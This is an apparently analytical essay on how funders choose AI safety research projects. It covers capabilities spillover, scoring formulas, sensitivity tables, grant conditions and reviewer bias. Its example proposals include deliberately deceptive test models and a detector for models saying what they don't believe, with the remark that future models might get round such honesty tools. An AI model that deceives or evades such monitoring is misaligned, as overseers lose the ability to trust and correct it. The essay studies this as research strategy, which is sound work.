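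The answer also depends on how likely the faster design is to work. If it has a one-in-ten chance of speeding up progress by 1%, the average speed-up is 0.1%. Publishing everything is then worth about 43 days, compared with 38 for the middle choice even if nobody leaks. Publishing everything is better whenever the average speed-up is below about 0.18%.

The team should therefore publish the detector now and ask two or three outside experts who wouldn't profit from the design how likely it is to work in a large model. If they think it probably won't work, the team should publish the mechanism too. If they think it probably will, the team should share the mechanism with a few people who need it for safety work and set a date to reconsider, since companies may have found the design by then.

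## Choose among projects: a funding decision worked through

A funder with a fixed budget has to weigh all these effects together, for many proposals at once and before anyone has done the research. Guest and colleagues recommend asking three questions about each proposal:

- How much would the project reduce the risk of accidents and misuse?
- How much would it add to those risks, through any of the four problems or in some other way?
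- Can anyone reduce the added risk?

These questions don't come with a scoring system, but a funder can still work through them in a fixed order. The funder writes a call for proposals that tells applicants what to explain, screens out weak proposals, has critics challenge the rest, compares the remaining proposals using rough numbers, attaches conditions to the grants, and later checks what happened. The third question matters throughout, because changing a proposal is often better than rejecting it.

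### What funders write in their calls

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has tried to keep some capabilities research out of a safety grant program by limiting the program's scope. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, a team could not get a grant to make a medical model more accurate just because accurate models harm fewer patients.

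*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post announcing the programme, said that research with high capabilities externalities was explicitly out of scope. A commenter argued that NSF had excluded only work that makes AI safer by making it more competent. On that reading, NSF could still fund a project that made a model more aware of its own situation, or one whose insights into models helped capabilities researchers more than safety researchers.

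The commenter is right about the text. NSF's rule concerns how a project makes AI safer and doesn't address spillover, which is the project's other effects. The research on induction heads would probably have passed because its purpose was to understand networks, but it also helped to inspire Hyena. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps because other programmes cover it. A funder worried about spillover would probably want to include that research, since resistance to computer-generated jailbreaks was one of the properties that did not rise with capability in the *Safetywashing* study.

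*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities discussed at a conference of more than 100 people, covers only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" means that research that does both still qualifies, including RLHF. A more useful idea in the paper is that some safety results give a company so little competitive edge that it would willingly share them with rivals, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. A funder could ask applicants whether a company would share their result with rivals. If it would, the result probably does little to speed up that company's products.

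Other recent calls steer applicants mostly by subject.

| Call | Total | Size of grants | Guidance on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | $20 million | Up to $1.5 million | No safety that comes mainly from better standard performance |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | 21 areas, of which eight are favourites and three face a high bar |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Two broad challenges, with other ideas welcome |
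| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | – | Up to $5 million or more | A research agenda with three aims |

Choosing subjects well can achieve much of what NSF wanted from its exclusion. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research lists among its favourite areas finding inputs that make AI agents misbehave in a competent, goal-directed way. That leaves out ordinary blunders, which developers will probably remove anyway as they make models more capable. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees mentored by one of its programme officers write up possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and interview outside experts. Neglectedness is close to additionality, though a subject neglected today can attract a company's whole research team next year.

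The Alignment Project's published criteria include no such test. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether anyone can act on the results, and the strength of the team. None concerns spillover or what companies would do anyway. The fourth asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators, which could favour work that companies would fund themselves. But each funder in the coalition may apply its own criteria, so some may have considered these questions. One of those funders is ARIA, which also has the £59 million programme on AI with mathematical guarantees.

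Schmidt Sciences wants a plausible argument that a project will meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced systems, but its selection criteria don't mention the risks a project might add. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* comes closer to addressing those risks, because it includes the research question of whether giving AI a richer model of the world makes it more robust or mainly better at getting round constraints. However, applicants don't have to answer that question about their own work.

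All four calls have closed. According to UK AISI's web page for *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* programme had a more specialised call, offering grants of up to $1 million for work on a subject about which companies had published very little. It closed in August 2026.

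A vague call for proposals makes every later step harder and makes it easier to pass off capabilities work as safety research. But a narrow list of topics might have put off many of the applicants who won the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, which went to fields as different as economics and learning theory. A funder can avoid most of both problems by leaving the subject open and being strict about what applicants must explain. For example, the call could require them to state who might use their results to build more capable AI, how much those people would gain, and why the safety benefit is worth it.

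### Screening and criticism

The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of the Alignment Project's more than 800 applications before choosing 60. If three reviewers each spent three hours on a proposal, assessing all 800 would take 7,200 hours, while assessing 101 would take about 900. So the first stage has to be quick. Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words at that stage, and the institute allowed 500 for describing the problem and the proposed solution.

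Applicants would need only two more sentences to say who else might do the work and who else might use it. Short answers are poor evidence about spillover, so at this stage the funder should reject only proposals with no real safety argument. NSF was stricter with full proposals. It returned them without review if they lacked any of four required sections, including one explaining in plain language what safety meant for the system and why it was critical.

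Guest and colleagues want applicants to explain in detail why their project reduces large-scale risks in particular, and want critics to attack that explanation (red-teaming). They also suggest that funders publish their own approach so that outsiders can criticise it. For a shortlist of 100, the funder could pay one critic per proposal to write a page arguing that the project will do harm or achieve nothing, and let the applicant reply. Reviewers would then score each proposal independently before discussing it, so that the most confident reviewer doesn't sway everyone else's scores.

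Schmidt Sciences finds that weak proposals often don't make clear what would happen if the project succeeded, or what anyone would learn if it failed. Critics can start by looking for this fault, because an applicant who can't describe success probably can't say who would misuse it.

### Scoring four proposals

Suppose four teams have reached this stage and each wants £500,000.

- The first team would build a better reward model, which predicts more accurately which answers people like. Like earlier work on RLHF, this would probably make models more capable, and companies already work hard on it.
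- The second would train small models to be deceptive on purpose, so that other researchers can check whether their safety methods notice. Companies have little wish to publish such models. The planted deception may not resemble the kind that arises by accident.
- The third would look inside a network for signs that the model is saying something it doesn't believe. Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, think such a detector might also uncover knowledge that a model hides, which developers could then use to get more out of it. They called the honesty tools of 2022 very fragile, and thought future models might get round them.
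- The fourth would build a benchmark for honesty. If it accidentally measured whether answers are true, larger models would do better just by knowing more. Schmidt Sciences considers a benchmark uncompetitive unless the applicant can argue credibly that it measures the right thing.

A simple score for each proposal is a × (G × h − L − D).

- G is the safety gain if the method keeps working in stronger systems.
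- h is the chance that it does.
- L is the harm from spillover.
- D is the expected harm from bad releases and false confidence.
- a is the chance that nobody else would do the work.

The harms are inside the brackets because a company that did the work anyway would cause them too. One point is worth a day of safety research by the whole field. If we again assume that powerful AI arriving a day sooner does as much harm as 20 days of that research do good, a spillover of 15 points means that powerful AI arrives 18 hours sooner.

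Every number in this table is invented.

| Proposal | G | h | L | D | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 60 | 40% | 15 | 5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Misaligned test models | 40 | 60% | 2 | 2 | 80% | 16 |
| Deception detector | 80 | 40% | 8 | 4 | 60% | 12 |
| Honesty benchmark | 30 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 70% | 7 |

For the detector, 80 × 0.4 is 32. Subtracting 12 for the two harms leaves 20, and 60% of that is 12. The detector has twice the potential of the test models but comes second because it is less likely to last and companies are more likely to build one themselves.

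### Which guesses change the ranking

The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Change | Reward model | Test models | Detector | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| No spillover from any project | 3.8 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Twice the spillover from every project | −2.2 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Detector has a 60% chance of lasting | 0.8 | 16 | 21.6 | 7 |
| Detector has a 20% chance of lasting | 0.8 | 16 | 2.4 | 7 |
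| Test models have a 60% chance of happening anyway | 0.8 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Nobody else would build the reward model | 4 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

Removing or doubling all the spillovers doesn't change the ranking, though doubling them makes the reward model a net harm. The detector's rank depends on the estimated chance that it will work in stronger systems. It ranks first, ahead of the test models, if that chance is above about 48%, and third, behind the benchmark, if it is below about 30%. Honest experts' estimates could easily differ by that much.

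Additionality can also change the ranking, but in this formula it can't make a beneficial project harmful, because it reduces benefit and harm by the same proportion. The reward model stays last even if nobody else would build it. The benchmark's main weakness is that it could create false confidence. If companies trained their models to pass it and officials believed the results, D could rise from 4 to above 14, and the project would do more harm than good.

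The funder can also use these sums to decide which uncertainties are worth paying to reduce. Suppose the funder can afford one project, and the detector's 40% is the average of two equally likely values, 60% and 20%. If a short pilot on models of several sizes could show which is right, the funder would choose the detector at 60% (21.6 points) and the test models at 20% (16 points), for an average of 18.8. Without the pilot, the best choice is worth 16, so the pilot is worth 2.8 points. If the uncertainty were instead about the detector's spillover, with an even chance of 0 or 16, finding out which is right would raise the average only from 16 to 16.4.

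Guest and colleagues' third question can also change the scores. The detector's team might agree to publish the tool but share the mechanism behind it with only a few people. If that cut the spillover from 8 points to 3 and the potential gain from 80 to 75, the score would rise from 12 to 13.8. Keeping part of the honesty benchmark secret, so that developers can't train on it, might cut D from 4 to 1 and raise its score from 7 to 9.1.

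The reward model needs a bigger change. Hendrycks and Woodside would rather model lasting human values, such as wellbeing and impartiality, than people's preferences about particular tasks, and they think this readily avoids spillover. *Safetywashing* makes that doubtful, because it found that scores on the ETHICS benchmark correlated closely with capability. A critic should ask for evidence that the redesigned project would do more than a larger model would.

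### When to accept less favourable projects

With £500,000, the funder would support the test models. With £1 million, it would add the detector, and with £1.5 million, the benchmark. A fourth £500,000 could go to the reward model but would gain only 0.8 points. If the same money would gain 5 points in next year's round, the funder should keep it until then.

Guest and colleagues make the same argument about the ratio of risk reduction to usefulness. They want public-interest funders to start with the projects that have the highest ratios, but a funder who spends a lot will run out of these or find that others have already paid for them. The best remaining project may then have a mediocre ratio and still do good. A foundation with £27 million that applied the standards of one with £500,000 would leave money unspent and useful work undone. The small foundation, if it copied the large one,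 would fund mediocre projects before it had paid for the best.

A funder with a larger budget also has to decide whether to support several kinds of research. Suppose the funder can make three grants. A first grant for test models is worth 16 points, a second 10 and a third 6, because later teams partly repeat earlier work. The values for detectors are 12, 8 and 5. Half of the experts are optimists who think detectors have a 60% chance of lasting, and half are pessimists who think the chance is 20%.

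| Three grants | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for test models | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| All for detectors | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| Two for test models, one for a detector | 47.6 | 28.4 | 38 |

The mixture wins on average, mainly because each further grant in one area adds less. If each of the three grants for test models were worth 16 points, they would beat the mixture by 48 to 44 on average. The mixture would then also be riskier, because its value would still depend on which experts were right about detectors. In practice, mixing also helps because different projects support each other. For example, a team with a deception detector needs deceptive models to try it on. Mixing also gives the funder a chance to learn which experts were right and move money towards their side in the next round.

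Even people who share the same aims often disagree. Guest and colleagues listed research into honesty, aversion to power, anomaly detection and deliberately misaligned models as promising ways to reduce large-scale risk, but some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples.

Spreading money across projects helps much less when experts disagree about whether a project does harm. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this "sign uncertainty" and explains that it can reduce the expected value of a goal so much that the funder stops giving it priority. A project with a 60% chance of doing 10 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 points of harm is worth only 2 points on average. Ten such grants would still be worth only 2 points each, and if they all rest on the same mistaken idea, they will all do harm. In such cases the funder should look for a change to the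 project that would remove the possible harm. The funder should also ask other funders why they declined, because a project that five careful funders rejected as dangerous may still find a sixth who accepts it.

An individual researcher can use the same calculations but can't work on four projects at once. Their project is one part of the whole field's portfolio, which is a reason to pick a good project that few others are working on, if they have the skills for it.

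### Conditions on the grant

The UK AI Security Institute pays most Alignment Project grants after each month's work, as long as the team reports on agreed milestones. A funder can use milestones to control side effects as well as delivery. The detector's team might get £50,000 for a pilot and the rest only if the method works on models of three different sizes. The agreement could also require the team to measure the models' general ability before and after applying the method, and to talk to the funder before publishing if that ability rises by more than an agreed amount.

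Sometimes the funder can pay for only part of a project. The institute's grant to Silverstein and Ganguli at Stanford covers work on making training more predictable and a test of whether a technical change makes it faster. Another funder could offer to pay only for the work on predictability. This would reduce the spillover only if the team couldn't easily find money for the speed test elsewhere, and it would be a mistake if the test were needed to show that the method works at scale.

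Publication rules belong in the agreement too. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the funders would probably decide case by case whether a team could publish or sell its results, and expectations might differ between government grants and venture capital. Settling these rules before the work begins would be safer.

### Checking what happened

At the end of an Alignment Project grant, the team submits a report and the institute checks whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. At that point it is too early to tell whether the method will still work on the next generation of models or whether companies will use it to speed up their products, so the funder needs to look again after a year or two.

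A funder can estimate how often good work depends on its support by checking what happened to the proposals it rejected. Suppose it turned down 20 good proposals, and within two years other people had done the work in 12 of them. The average chance that such work would not happen without the funder was then closer to 40% than to the 70% or 80% reviewers might have guessed. The comparison is imperfect, since the rejected proposals may have been less attractive to everyone, but it takes little effort and there are few other ways to check whether work depends on the funder.

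The funder should check reviewers' forecasts in the same way. If reviewers gave each of 30 methods a 40% chance of working in stronger systems, about 12 should have worked. If only four did, the next round's estimates should be lower. To make this comparison, the funder has to keep each reviewer's original numbers instead of a single agreed score.

### How the procedure can fail

Applicants learn what reviewers want to read. A team that wants to train models more cheaply can describe its project as making safety research affordable, and the description may even be true. One way to spot relabelled capabilities work is to delete the safety argument from the proposal and ask whether a product team would still want to run exactly the same experiments. If so, the research was not designed around the safety argument. The project may still have value, but the funder should assume that companies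 will do it and that its spillover is high.

Reviewers can have a financial stake too, since the people best able to judge a new training method often work for companies that would profit from it or hope to. NSF barred staff of its two philanthropic partners from joining proposals, even as unpaid collaborators. The Alignment Project gives the final assessment to a panel independent of the researchers who helped applicants improve their proposals. These rules are sensible, but neither covers a reviewer whose employer would gain from the result. Several AI companies also help fund the Alignment Project, and its for-profit applicants may receive venture capital in return for shares. Those investors would earn more if a product sold well, so they should not be the ones to estimate how much harm its sales would do.

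Company staff know better than anyone whether their employer plans to do the work, so excluding them altogether would lose that information. The funder can ask them for facts and leave the scoring to others. Independent reviewers also have preferences. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of 21 areas was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew well.

Scores can also make guesses look like measurements. The test models scored 16, but if G, h and a were each a quarter too high, the correct score would be about 6, and if each were a quarter too low, it would be about 34. The gap between 16 and 12 therefore means very little. Choosing the proposals with the highest scores adds another error. Suppose 100 proposals are all worth 5 points, and reviewers' estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The ten highest scores will average about 9.5, and the funder will be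 disappointed by nearly all of those proposals. It helps to be suspicious of very high scores and to use the numbers mainly to find which guess the decision depends on.

The opposite mistake is to reject good work because of a small side effect. If the funder refused any project with a spillover above 5 points, it would turn down the detector and might support the benchmark instead, gaining 7 points rather than 12. Giving every reviewer a veto would also block good projects. If each of five reviewers has a 15% chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, at least one will object 56% of the time, whereas a majority will object less than 3% of the time. After a single objection, the funder should look for a safer version of the project, and reject the project only if the likely harm is large compared with the benefit.
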